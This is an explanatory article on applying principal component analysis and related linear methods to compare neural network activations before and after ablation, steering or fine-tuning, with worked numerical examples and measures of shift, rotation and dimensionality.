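# Linear dimensionality reduction for tracking change in neural network activations

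## Activations as points, and what principal component analysis does to them

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that describes a cloud of points in many dimensions by the few directions along which the points spread out most. It is a form of linear dimensionality reduction, which uses a fixed linear map to turn each long list of measurements into a shorter one. Researchers who study artificial neural networks apply PCA to the numbers a network produces internally while it processes an input. They often want to compare two states of the same network, such as before and after removing a part of it or training it further.

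Such a comparison usually produces a plot of two clouds of points, or a few percentages, and a claim that the network's internal representation has moved, turned or shrunk. How well the results support that claim depends on what PCA keeps and discards, which follows from its definition.

### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network transforms its input in a series of layers. For a given input, each layer produces a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called the layer's activation. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one activation per token at every layer. An activation made of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so similar activations lie close together and a change to the network moves the points.

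Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. The layers come in blocks of two parts: an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Leaving normalisation steps aside, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the stream after block ℓ as

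h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention module has made its addition. Traced back to the start, the residual stream is the token's initial embedding plus the sum of everything that the attention modules and MLPs have added since. This has practical consequences for anyone tracking change. Activations from different depths have the same length, so they fit into one plot. And whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, which means that a change made early usually remains visible further on.

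Activations also depend on where in a block they are measured. ICLR Blogposts' *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* records six vectors in each block: the outputs of the two normalisation steps, of the attention module and of the MLP, and the residual stream after each of the two additions. A statement about "the activations of block 10" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which vector.

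To analyse a set of activations, researchers stack them as the rows of an activation matrix X, with n rows for n inputs or tokens and d columns for the d dimensions. In LLaMA-7B, one of the two language models in the ICLR study, d is 4096, which is too many axes to look at together. Picking out a few of them would not help much, so a useful summary has to find its directions in the data. The residual stream, as Barez and colleagues explain, contains no operation that singles out its axes, and a direction that carries meaning may run at any angle to them. Individual axes do have a distinct role in the hidden units of an MLP, because a nonlinear function acts on each number separately.

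### From the covariance matrix to the components

PCA begins by centring. One computes the mean activation μ, the average of all rows, and subtracts it from each row, so that the cloud sits around the origin. With X_c for the centred matrix, the covariance matrix is

C = X_cᵀX_c / n

a table of d rows and d columns. (Some software divides by n − 1, which rescales all variances alike and leaves the directions as they were.) The diagonal of C holds the variance of each coordinate. The other entries show which coordinates rise and fall together: the entry in row 3, column 309 does this for the third and the 309th, to use the example that Feucht (2026) gives in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*. The matrix is only an estimate from whatever activations one has collected. Feucht drew 800 two-dimensional points from a distribution with variances 0.9 and 3.5 and covariance −0.8, and the sample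 came out at 0.95, 3.43 and −0.88.

Now take any direction, given by a vector u of length 1. The score of a centred activation x along u is the dot product x·u, and the average squared score over all rows, which is the variance along u, equals uᵀCu. The first principal component is the u that makes this number largest. Since u must keep its length, the maximisation needs a Lagrange multiplier λ, and setting the derivative of uᵀCu − λ(uᵀu − 1) to zero gives

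Cu = λu

A vector u that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of C, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ gives uᵀCu = λ, so the eigenvalue is the variance along that direction. The first principal component is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second component maximises the variance among all directions perpendicular to the first; it is the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue, and so on down to the d-th. Because C is symmetric, a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors always exists.

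Programs commonly skip the covariance matrix and, as *Supervised Linear Dimension-Reduction Methods* (2021) notes, find the components directly by a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the data. The SVD factors the centred matrix as X_c = USVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and S is diagonal. Substituting this into the definition of C gives C = V(S²/n)Vᵀ, so the columns of V are the principal components and each squared singular value divided by n is an eigenvalue. Feucht warns against assuming that every use of SVD is PCA, because the SVD can factor any matrix and people also apply it to a network's weights, which is a different analysis from PCA on activations.

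The last step is to project the activations onto the top k components. With these components as the columns of a matrix W, the scores X_cW replace the d numbers of each activation with k numbers. If k = 2, the scores can be plotted directly in a scatter plot. Scores on different components are uncorrelated across the data set. The explained variance of a component is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all eigenvalues, and the explained variance of a set of components is the sum of their individual values.

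Some properties of the solution make two separate fits hard to compare. If u solves the problem then so does −u, so a plot and its mirror image carry the same information. When two eigenvalues are equal, any perpendicular pair of directions in their common plane does equally well, and when they are nearly equal, a slightly different sample can rotate the axes by a large angle. Variance also depends on squared distances, which gives a few extreme points great weight. ICLR Blogposts reports this problem in both GPT-2 and LLaMA, where the activation vector at the first position of a text is far longer than the others in the middle layers. Such vectors can hide the structure among the rest, so the study often omits them.

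### A worked example

Suppose a layer with two units produces the activations (13, 5), (7, −1), (11, 1) and (9, 3) for four inputs. Their mean is (10, 2), and subtracting it leaves (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The average square of the first coordinate is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5, and the average square of the second is also 5. The average product of the two coordinates is (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. The covariance matrix therefore has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5).

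The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix C solve (5 − λ)² − 16 = 0, so λ is either 9 or 1. For λ = 9, a vector u satisfies Cu = λu only if its two coordinates are equal, so the first principal component is the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. The second is the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2. The total variance is 9 + 1 = 10, and the first component accounts for 90% of it, while each original unit accounts for half.

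The four activations have scores of 4.24 (3√2), −4.24, 0 and 0 along the first component. With only this component, the first two activations can be reconstructed exactly, but the third and fourth are both reconstructed as the mean and become indistinguishable, because they differed only in the discarded 10% of the variance.

The example also shows what centring does. The same computation on the uncentred activations gives a matrix with the rows (105, 24) and (24, 9). Its leading eigenvector lies about 13 degrees from the first axis, close to the direction from the origin to the mean (11 degrees) and far from the diagonal at 45 degrees. It accounts for 97% of the summed squares, most of which comes from the cloud's distance from the origin. Some analysts leave out centring on purpose. *Two derivations of Principal Component Analysis on datasets of distributions* (2023) mentions doing so for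 high-dimensional sparse data, and ICLR Blogposts does so to keep the origin in its place. This is legitimate, but percentages from centred and uncentred analyses measure different things.

### Two aims, one solution, and where the method came from

So far the aim has been to keep as much variance as possible. One can also start from the wish to lose as little as possible when rebuilding each activation from its scores. The rebuilt version, with the mean added back, is

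x̂ = μ + WWᵀ(x − μ)

and the reconstruction error is the squared distance between x and x̂, averaged over the data. *Unsupervised and Supervised Principal Component Analysis* (2019) shows that minimising this error leads to the same eigenvalue problem, and distinguishes the error from that of linear regression. Regression measures how far a point lies from the line in the direction of the variable one wants to predict. PCA has no such privileged variable and measures the perpendicular distance.

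Maximising the variance kept also minimises the reconstruction error, as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) shows in a few lines. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of a centred activation is the sum of its squared scores on any full set of perpendicular directions. Averaged over the data, this sum is the total variance, which is the same for any choice of directions. The variance along the k directions kept and the reconstruction error add up to this fixed total, so one is largest when the other is smallest. In the worked example, the variance kept is 9 and the reconstruction error is 1, which is the average of the four activations' squared errors of 0, 0, 2 and 2.

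Neither aim depends on how the network uses its activations. "Least error" means least squared distance in activation space, with every direction weighted equally. But a direction in which the points barely move may still strongly affect the output.

The two aims have separate origins. *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) traces the minimum-error version to Pearson's *On lines and planes of closest fit to systems of points* (1901) and the maximum-variance version to Harold Hotelling's *Analysis of a complex of statistical variables into principal components* (1933). Jolliffe and Cadima's *Principal component analysis* (2016) combines them, describing a technique that makes large datasets easier to interpret while losing as little information as possible. *Linear Dimensionality Reduction* (2014) treats the larger family of methods to which principal component analysis belongs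 as optimisation problems over matrices, each with its own objective, and corrects the common belief that all such problems can be solved by finding eigenvectors.

Neuroscientists began using PCA when they started recording many neurons at once, which produces data much like an activation matrix. The review *Multiregion neuronal activity* calls it the most common way to project such recordings into few dimensions, and reports that far fewer dimensions than neurons usually capture most of the variance. In recordings from the premotor cortex, *Structure and variability of delay activity in premotor cortex* found that two components captured 82% of the variance in one subject and 89% in the other, and that six captured 95% and 96%. These figures exclude trial-to-trial variation, because the activity was averaged over repeated trials of the same reaching movement before PCA was fitted.

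Researchers also disagree about what the resulting pictures mean. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, from a group that says it introduced PCA to such data twenty years earlier, disputes a well-known finding of rotating activity by Churchland and colleagues. It argues that anyone who reduces the data with a method such as PCA and then adjusts the axes to bring out a rotation should expect to find one.

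Researchers were applying PCA to artificial neural networks before the current wave of interpretability research. Barez and colleagues recount that in 1991 Jeffrey Elman applied it to the hidden states of a small recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time, and traced the path of those states from word to word. Plots of language-model activations along two principal components descend directly from that work.

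### What makes the points move

An ablation removes part of the network's computation to find out what depends on it. A zero ablation replaces the output of a component, such as an attention module or a set of neurons, with zeros. A mean ablation uses the component's average output instead, which preserves its typical contribution and removes only what varies from input to input. Other neutral values are possible, such as the component's output on a deliberately altered input. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), for example, damages MLP or attention components and measures how far the hidden states drift from those of the intact model.

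Directional ablation is more selective. It leaves the component in place and takes out only the part of each activation that lies along a chosen direction, or within a chosen subspace, the flat space spanned by several directions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the general formula, here with B for a matrix whose perpendicular, unit-length columns span the subspace:

h′ = h − αBBᵀh

Setting α = 1 removes the part inside the subspace, and smaller values only weaken it. The product BBᵀ is the same kind of projection that PCA uses to rebuild an activation from its scores, except that PCA keeps the projected part and directional ablation discards it.

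Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights through further training on new data, so the same text can produce different activations at every layer. Steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, h′ = h + αv, without changing the weights. Every point at the layer where the vector is added moves by the same amount. A longer context shifts a given token's activation without changing the network, because the attention modules have more text to draw on.

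For ablation, steering and fine-tuning, one can run the same text through both versions of the network and subtract each token's activation before the change from its activation after it, which gives the activation difference. With longer context, this works only for tokens that occur in both the short and the long text, and their positions may have changed. In all these cases, the analyst has to choose which activations to fit the components to, and the resulting projection depends heavily on that choice.

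### Probes, superposition and sparse autoencoders

PCA uses no labels, unlike a linear probe. A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the activation alone. If the probe succeeds, the property is linearly decodable at that layer, though the network may not use it.

*Beyond Accuracy* shows why combining probes with directional ablation requires care. The study estimated subspaces associated with the language of a text, removed them from activations on multilingual mathematics problems, and tested whether probes could still identify the language. A frozen probe, trained on the unedited activations, shows only whether the ablation disrupted that particular classifier. A probe retrained on the edited activations tests whether the information is still there. Language remained linearly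 decodable after complete removal of either estimated subspace, so the removed directions had captured only part of what the activations carry about language.

Information may spread over so many directions because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (internal counterparts of recognisable concepts) than its activations have dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but many more can be nearly perpendicular, with some interference between them. PCA returns at most d components, all exactly perpendicular, so if the hypothesis holds, it cannot give each feature its own axis. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models.

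Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a response to it. An SAE is a small network with a dictionary of directions, which need not be perpendicular and usually outnumber the dimensions several times over. It learns to approximate each activation as a weighted sum of only a few of these directions. In the standard version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error, as PCA does, plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero.

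The two descriptions can give very different impressions of the same change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared activations before and after fine-tuning by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The similarity stayed above 0.960 for the raw activations but fell as low as 0.557 for their SAE coefficients. The paper interprets this gap as divergence that the raw vectors conceal. But some of the gap may come from the SAE itself, because it switches features on and off, so a small change in an activation can considerably change which features are active, and because this SAE came from before the fine-tuning.

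## Choosing the axes: before, after, pooled or difference

PCA takes one activation matrix, but comparing two network states produces two. The analyst therefore has to choose which activations to fit PCA on and which mean to subtract before projecting. Depending on these choices, the same change can dominate the plot or not appear in it.

### Five designs

Let x_i and x′_i be the activations for input i before and after the change. The before activations have mean μ and covariance matrix C, and the after activations have mean μ′ and covariance matrix C′. The mean shift is Δ = μ′ − μ. The differences d_i = x′_i − x_i have mean Δ and covariance matrix C_d.

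| Design | What the analyst projects | Mean to subtract | Components are eigenvectors of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-fitted | both states | μ | C |
| After-fitted | both states | μ′ | C′ |
| Separate | each state, on its own components | μ before, μ′ after | C before, C′ after |
| Pooled | both states | (μ + μ′)/2 | (C + C′)/2 + ΔΔᵀ/4 |
| Difference, centred | the differences d_i | Δ | C_d |
| Difference, uncentred | the differences d_i | none | C_d + ΔΔᵀ |

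The pooled matrix stacks the before and after rows, equal in number, and is centred on their joint mean. This mean lies halfway between μ and μ′, so the centre of each cloud is Δ/2 away from it, and the pooled covariance is the average of the two covariance matrices plus ΔΔᵀ/4. Only the pooled fit and the uncentred difference fit use the mean shift to choose directions. Scores on before-fitted or after-fitted axes can still show a shift if it lies partly along the retained axes.

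### A uniform shift under each design

For example, a two-dimensional cloud of points might have mean 0, variance 9 along x, variance 1 along y and no correlation between x and y. The change then moves every point by δ along y, as adding a steering vector would.

The first before-fitted component is x, and its scores stay the same because no point has moved along x. The second component is y, and every score on it rises by δ. That shift is easy to see in two dimensions, but in a layer with 4096 dimensions y might be the 300th component and easily overlooked. After-fitted axes give the same result here, because adding the same vector to every point leaves the covariance matrix unchanged.

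Before-fitted and after-fitted axes can differ when the spread of the activations changes. Suppose the activations start with variance 9 along x and 1 along y. If an ablation sets every x-coordinate to zero, the first before-fitted component is x and shows the activations collapsing to a point. The first after-fitted component is y, along which the two states are identical. If fine-tuning instead raises the variance along y to 16, the first after-fitted component is y and shows the activations spreading out, while the first before-fitted component is still x and doesn't show the change.

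Separate fits, each centred on its own mean, produce two identical plots for any δ. This is a general result. The average score of a state along any direction u, after subtraction of that state's own mean, is

(1/n) Σ u·(x_i − μ) = u·((1/n) Σ x_i − μ) = u·(μ − μ) = 0

If the analyst centres each state on its own mean, the average score along any axis u is zero, even when both states share the same axes. The difference between the two averages is then zero apart from rounding, however the network changed. A shift measure built from average scores, such as the published PCA shift score discussed with the fine-tuning studies, can only work if the analyst subtracts the same mean from both states.

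In the pooled fit, the variance is 9 along x and 1 + δ²/4 along y. The first component is therefore x until δ passes √32, about 5.66, and y after that. The two clouds coincide along the first component at δ = 5, but at δ = 6 it separates them cleanly and accounts for 53% of the variance.

*Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model in two stages and pooled its activations for material from both stages. The two groups overlapped completely on the first two components, which explained less than 7% and less than 6% of the variance, although a linear probe found a direction that separated them. The groups were inputs to one network rather than two states of a network, but the geometry is the same.

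The factor is 1/4 when both states supply the same number of rows, and p(1 − p) when the shifted state supplies a fraction p of them. This matters when a plot includes several models. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) stacks the activations of a base model and four fine-tuned versions, centres the stack, and draws arrows from the base model's mean to that of each version. If only one of five models moved in the δ example, it would have to move by 7.07 before the first component turned towards the shift. The paper uses its two-dimensional plots only as illustrations and measures drift as the distance between mean activations in the full space, which is safer because a projection can shorten that distance.

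*Steering Awareness* (2025) lists another variant, which centres a concept's activations on a baseline and then runs PCA. If we centre the after cloud on the before mean, the second moment along y is 1 + δ², and the first component switches to y at a shift of only 2.83.

The last option is to fit the axes to the differences. In the example, every d_i is the vector (0, δ). Centring subtracts this vector from each row and leaves a matrix of zeros, which has no direction of greatest variance. Without centring, the second-moment matrix of the differences has a single nonzero eigenvalue, δ², and its eigenvector is y. The uncentred fit therefore recovers the direction of the shift exactly, however small δ is, because subtracting each activation from its partner cancels the variance along x.

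Real changes affect some inputs more than others. Suppose each point also moves along x by an amount that averages zero and has variance s². The centred fit returns x, the direction in which the effect varies most from input to input. The uncentred fit returns y if δ² is larger than s², and x if it is smaller. The description "PCA on the differences" is therefore incomplete unless it includes whether the differences were centred.

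The name of a software option can be a poor guide to whether it keeps the mean shift. *EasySteer* (2025), a framework for steering language models, has an option called Center PCA, which keeps it. The option subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members, leaving d_i/2 and −d_i/2. These average to zero whatever the shift, so their covariance matrix is one quarter of the uncentred difference matrix. The other option, Diff PCA, runs on the differences directly and discards the shift if the PCA routine centres its input, as standard routines do.

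### Signs, order and overlaid plots

The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so a plot of two components has four equally valid versions, with either axis, both or neither flipped. A cloud of points that seems to have moved from left to right between two separate fits may therefore not have moved.

Small shifts in variance can also reverse the order of the components. Suppose the variances along two directions are 9.0 and 8.9 before the change and 8.9 and 9.0 after it. The first and second components swap, and the plot turns by 90 degrees even though the cloud of activations has barely changed.

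Even when the components' signs and order match, the coordinates refer to different axes. The point (2, −1) stands for μ + 2u₁ − u₂ in the before plot, where u₁ and u₂ are the before components, and for μ′ + 2u′₁ − u′₂ in the after plot. Overlaying the plots makes these two activations look identical. Mapping back to the full space before comparing avoids this problem. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate 64-component PCA for each combination of dataset, model and input format, trained probes on the scores, and mapped the probe directions back to the original dimensions before comparing them between datasets.

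Labelled examples can determine the sign of a component. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes the usual procedure for a component fitted to centred differences between paired examples. A majority vote over labelled examples at each layer orients the component so that higher scores go with the concept. *EasySteer* compares the average projections of the positive and negative examples and flips the component if the positive average is lower.

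### The difference of means

The mean shift Δ can be computed without any components, and it has a definite sign and length as well as a direction. In the example it equals (0, δ) exactly. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) uses the same constant-shift case to compare ways of constructing steering vectors, and points out that PCA on the differences is undefined there. It also proves that the mean difference is the best single vector, by mean squared distance, for moving each activation to its partner. The average of |d_i − v|² equals |Δ − v|² plus the total variance of the differences. That variance does not depend on v, so the average is smallest when v = Δ.

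Their experiments agree with the theory. On Llama-7B-Chat, steering with the mean difference gave higher accuracy than steering with the first component of the differences for all seven behaviours, including refusal (90% against 64%) and wealth seeking (62% against 56%). However, the PCA vectors had unit length and were multiplied by at most 3, while the mean difference kept its original length. Part of the gap may therefore come from the size of the added vector rather than its direction.

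*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) combines the two approaches. For each prompt, it subtracts the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, then centres these differences and finds their leading components. It merges the components into one vector and rescales it to the length of the mean difference, Δ. If Δ lies outside the span of those components, the rescaled vector cannot point in the same direction as Δ.

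The difference of means, Δ, also misses changes that leave the mean in place. If the activations for half of the inputs move by δ along y and the rest move by −δ, Δ is zero, but PCA on the differences returns y with or without centring. Δ is also zero when a cloud of activations widens or narrows around a fixed mean.

### Contrastive PCA

The direction of largest variance need not be the direction in which the variance has changed. Contrastive PCA looks for the change. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*, proposed it as a replacement for the habit of running PCA on each dataset and comparing the plots by eye. It takes the leading eigenvectors of

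C′ − αC

where C′ belongs to the target data, C belongs to a background dataset, and α ≥ 0 sets how heavily background variance counts against a direction. With α = 0 this is ordinary PCA on the target. As α grows without limit, only directions in which the background does not vary remain eligible. Suitable backgrounds include measurements at time zero or before a treatment, so for a changed network the before state is the natural choice.

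In one demonstration, Abid and colleagues placed handwritten zeros and ones over photographs of grass. Ordinary PCA mostly captured variation in the grass and mixed the digits together. Contrastive PCA separated the zeros and ones into two clusters, using other grass photographs as the background and α = 2.

Suppose a change raises the variance along y from 1 to 4 and leaves the variance along x at 9. The first component of ordinary PCA is x in both states. The matrix C′ − C has 0 and 3 on its diagonal, so contrastive PCA with α = 1 returns y. A uniform shift leaves C′ equal to C, so the contrastive matrix C′ − αC becomes (1 − α)C. For α below 1, the leading direction is x. For α above 1, both eigenvalues are negative, and y leads because its eigenvalue is closer to zero. Contrastive PCA with α = 2 therefore returns the correct direction in the δ example, but it would return the same direction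 if δ were zero.

The dependence on α is the method's main weakness, according to de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA*. In one of their synthetic datasets, α = 2.6 recovered the structure they had planted, while 2.2 and 3.0 did not. In a set of face photographs, α = 0.2 produced tidy clusters that reflected skin colour instead of the facial expressions that distinguished the two conditions. Without the labels, an analyst could easily have preferred that result. Their generalised version has no α. Its symmetric form maximises

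uᵀ(C′ − C)u / uᵀ(C′ + C)u

which is 1 for a direction in which only the after state varies, −1 for a direction in which only the before state varies, and 0 where the variances are equal. When the variance along y rises from 1 to 4, the ratio is 0.6 for y and 0 for x. After a uniform shift it is 0 in every direction.

Linear discriminant analysis finds the directions that best distinguish one dataset from the other, so it would pick up the uniform shift. Neither version of contrastive PCA aims to distinguish the datasets. However, in *Response to comment on "Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets"*, de Oliveira and Sjulson (2025) agree with their critics that generalised contrastive PCA and linear discriminant analysis belong to one family of eigenvalue problems.

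*Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied contrastive PCA to instruction-tuned language models, with the base version of each model as the background. Both versions processed the same 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless instructions. The study centred each version's activations on their own mean, which removes any overall shift between the versions, but the fit can still show how far apart the two kinds of prompt lie in the tuned model.

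The study chose α = 100 from eight candidates by how well a probe could separate harmful from harmless prompts, so it used labels in a method that nominally needs none. At this value, a direction has a positive eigenvalue only if its variance in the tuned model is more than a hundred times its variance in the base model. With 1,000 prompts and several thousand dimensions, many directions have no measured variance in the base model, and such a large α favours them. Directions fitted on half of the prompts nonetheless separated the other half too, with group means 2.7 to 3.2 standard deviations apart in the four main models.

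### Prompts, token positions and averages

The covariance matrix depends on the prompts as much as on the network. If the prompts in the δ example varied less along x, with a variance of 2 instead of 9, the first pooled component would switch from x to y at δ = 2 instead of 5.66. A narrow set of prompts makes a given shift easier to find, but the result may not hold for other text.

Both states must process the same text, so that any nonzero difference between their activations comes from the change. With unrelated texts, the differences also include variation between the texts. In the example, random pairing gives the differences a variance of 18 along x and 2 along y, and the uncentred fit returns y only once δ exceeds 4. The same problem arises if each version of a language model writes its own continuation before the activations are compared, because the words will differ. Chat formatting,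 which wraps a prompt in extra tokens, must also match.

One can also hold the content of the text fixed and vary something else, as *Beyond Accuracy* did with mathematics problems in eleven languages. Its within-problem method subtracts each problem's average over the translations, rescales the remainders to equal length and runs centred PCA on them. The study compares this with an older method that averages over problems first, which leaves eleven language means and so at most ten components. Ten components can leave out much of the variation. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, ten within-problem components captured 47.9% of the variation between translations of held-out problems, and a hundred captured 74.0%. As a control, the study also used ordinary PCA without language labels. In the layers where capture was lowest on a second set of problems, ordinary PCA captured more than the language means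 did in two of the four models.

Averaging by class or by state removes the scatter within each group. In the δ example the two averages are (0, 0) and (0, δ), and PCA on these two points returns y for any δ. This axis explains 100% of the variance, but only because any two points lie on a line. A plot of averages also cannot show whether the groups overlap.

Token position can make a surprisingly large difference. In GLM-Z1, *Beyond Accuracy* compared activations just before and just after the short marker that opens the model's reasoning, and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.645. The order of the components can also change with token position. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) fitted PCA to differences between contrasting texts and classified examples using one component at a time. On a dataset about cities, the first component was 99% accurate at the answer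 token but 51% accurate at the full stop, where the second component reached 97%. On a dataset of comparisons, the useful component moved from first to fourth.

Most studies use the last token of the prompt because attention in these models only reaches backwards, so only the last token can draw on the whole text. Lee and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts were weakly separated at the first token, but substantially separated at the last token and in the average over all tokens. Yao and colleagues found that, in deeper layers, the difference of means generally separated rhetorical from information-seeking questions better at the last token than in the average.

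### Matching the design to the question

Before-fitted axes suit questions about what happened to structure that existed before the change, while after-fitted axes or contrastive PCA suit structure that appeared with it. A pooled fit is useful for checking whether the two states form separate clouds, though overlap on its first components does not rule out a shift. Δ, computed in the full space, gives the size and direction of the average movement, and centred PCA on the differences describes how the movement varies between inputs. Separate fits are appropriate only for quantities that do not depend on shared coordinates, such as explained variance.

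## Measuring a shift, a rotation, a rescaling and a loss of dimensions

Readers of a plot have to judge the size of a change by eye. Quantifying it requires choosing which kind of change to measure. A cloud of activations can move as a whole (a shift), keep its shape but spread along different directions (a rotation), grow or shrink (a rescaling), or flatten until it fills fewer dimensions (a loss of dimensions). Real changes often combine these, and every common measure ignores at least one of them.

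Suppose a layer has four units whose activations have mean zero, variances of 9, 4, 1 and 0 along the four axes, and no correlation between axes. The total variance is 14, and the first two axes account for 13 of it.

### Shift and scale

The length |Δ| of the mean shift gives its size in the units of the activations. Dividing |Δ| by the square root of the total variance, which is the typical distance of an activation from the mean, helps show whether the shift is large. If every activation moves by 3 along the fourth axis, |Δ| is 3 and the ratio is 3/√14, or 0.80. This shift does not change total variance, subspace angles, Procrustes distance, CCA or CKA, because they are all computed after subtracting each state's own mean.

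Some studies compare the two means by their cosine similarity instead. In *Understanding Multilingual Medical ASR Adaptation Through Layer-Wise Analysis*, Kahali, Bose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the speech recogniser Whisper on medical recordings and reported both this cosine and linear CKA at each layer. The two measures complement each other because the cosine compares the means, which CKA removes by centring. But the cosine depends on how far the cloud lies from the origin. If the mean is (10, 0, 0, 0), a shift of 3 along the fourth axis gives a cosine of 0.96. If it is (100, 0, 0, 0), the same shift gives a cosine above 0.999.

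Total variance is the natural measure of a rescaling. Doubling every centred activation raises it from 14 to 56, while shifts and rotations don't change it. However, it can't distinguish uniform growth from growth in one direction. The total would also be 56 if only the variance along the first axis had risen, from 9 to 51.

### How many dimensions the cloud fills

The participation ratio turns the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d into an effective number of dimensions:

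P = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

If k directions share the variance equally, P equals k, and if one direction has all of it, P equals 1. In the example P is 14²/(81 + 16 + 1) = 196/98 = 2.0, although three axes have some variance. Shifts, rotations and uniform rescalings don't change P. Neuroscientists also use P to measure dimensionality. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* reports about five dimensions in one monkey's motor cortex while the monkey prepared a reach and seven while it moved.

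Suppose an ablation now deletes the first axis by setting every score along it to the average. The variances become 0, 4, 1 and 0, and P falls to 25/17, or 1.47. Deleting the third axis instead gives 1.74, and deleting the second gives 1.22. Each ablation removes one dimension, but P falls by different amounts, and it falls most when the second axis is deleted, even though the first has the most variance. P measures how evenly the variance is spread, so it can rise when a dimension disappears. For example, a cloud with variances 100, 1 and 1 has a P of 1.04, which rises to 2 when the first axis is deleted. A change in P is therefore hard to interpret without the eigenvalues.

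### How far a subspace has turned

Principal angles compare two subspaces of the same activation space, such as the planes of the top two components before and after a change. The first angle is the smallest one between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. To compute them, one places the top k components of each state in the columns of matrices W and W′ and takes the singular values of WᵀW′, which are the cosines of the angles θ₁, …, θ_k. The chordal distance combines the angles into one number:

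√(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θ_k)

It runs from 0 for identical subspaces to √k for perpendicular ones.

If the second axis of the example rotates by 30° towards the fourth, the variance of 4 lies along a new direction between them. The top planes before and after the rotation still share the first axis, so the angles are 0° and 30° and the chordal distance is 0.5. The angles and distance would be zero with k = 1, because the first component has not moved, and with k = 4, because both subspaces would be the whole space.

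Angles between subspaces give every retained direction equal weight, so swapping two nearly tied components changes the angles as much as it changes a plot, even when the subspaces are estimated without noise. If the variances along three fixed directions changed from 9, 2.1 and 1.9 to 9, 1.9 and 2.1, the plane of the top two components would turn by 90°.

We can avoid this by projecting the activations from after the change onto the components from before it and measuring how much of their variance is captured. In the example, the plane of the first two axes captured 13 of the 14 units of variance before the 30° turn and captures 9 + 4·cos²30° = 12 afterwards.

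The alignment index in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* (Elsayed, Lara and colleagues, 2016) instead divides the variance that one state's components capture in another state's data by the most that any subspace of the same size could capture there. The index is 1 if the two subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. It is 12/13, or 0.92, for the 30° turn and 10.9/11.1, or 0.98, for the near-tie just described. The index depends on which state supplies the components, so a study should report which one it used or compute the index both ways.

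Elsayed and colleagues recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another, and compared activity while the animal prepared a reach with activity during the movement. With ten components per period, the index was close to zero in both monkeys. Random subspaces of a large space are nearly perpendicular anyway, so they also drew random sets of ten dimensions according to the covariance of all the data. These random sets had a higher index than the real ones, which means the dimensions used in the two periods were more separate than chance would produce.

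### Clouds that share no axes

All the angle measures assume that both states use the same coordinates. When they don't, one can look for the best match between the clouds before measuring what is left. Procrustes distance allows rotations and reflections of the centred activations X_c and measures the remaining gap to X′_c:

min over Q of ‖X′_c − X_cQ‖² = ‖X_c‖² + ‖X′_c‖² − 2‖X_cᵀX′_c‖_*

Here Q ranges over matrices with QᵀQ = I, ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries and ‖·‖_* is the sum of singular values. The formula appears in Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. The paper first rescales each matrix to length 1, so the squared distance lies between 0 and 2 and is unaffected by uniform rescaling. The squared distance is zero for the 30° rotation, 0.80 when the first axis is deleted and 0.07 when the third is deleted.

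Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows much more than a rotation. It finds a weighted sum of the units in one state and a weighted sum of the units in the other that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs, then finds a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The resulting canonical correlations are again cosines of principal angles, but in a space where each unit is a vector with one entry per input. The angles lie between the subspaces that the two sets of units span there, so the two states needn't have the same axes or even the same number of units.

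*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced canonical correlation analysis as a way to compare neural networks. SVCCA first reduces each layer by singular value decomposition, keeping enough directions to explain 99% of the variance, and then averages the canonical correlations between the reduced layers. Using it, Raghu and colleagues found that 25 well-chosen directions in a 512-unit layer gave nearly the full accuracy on an image task.

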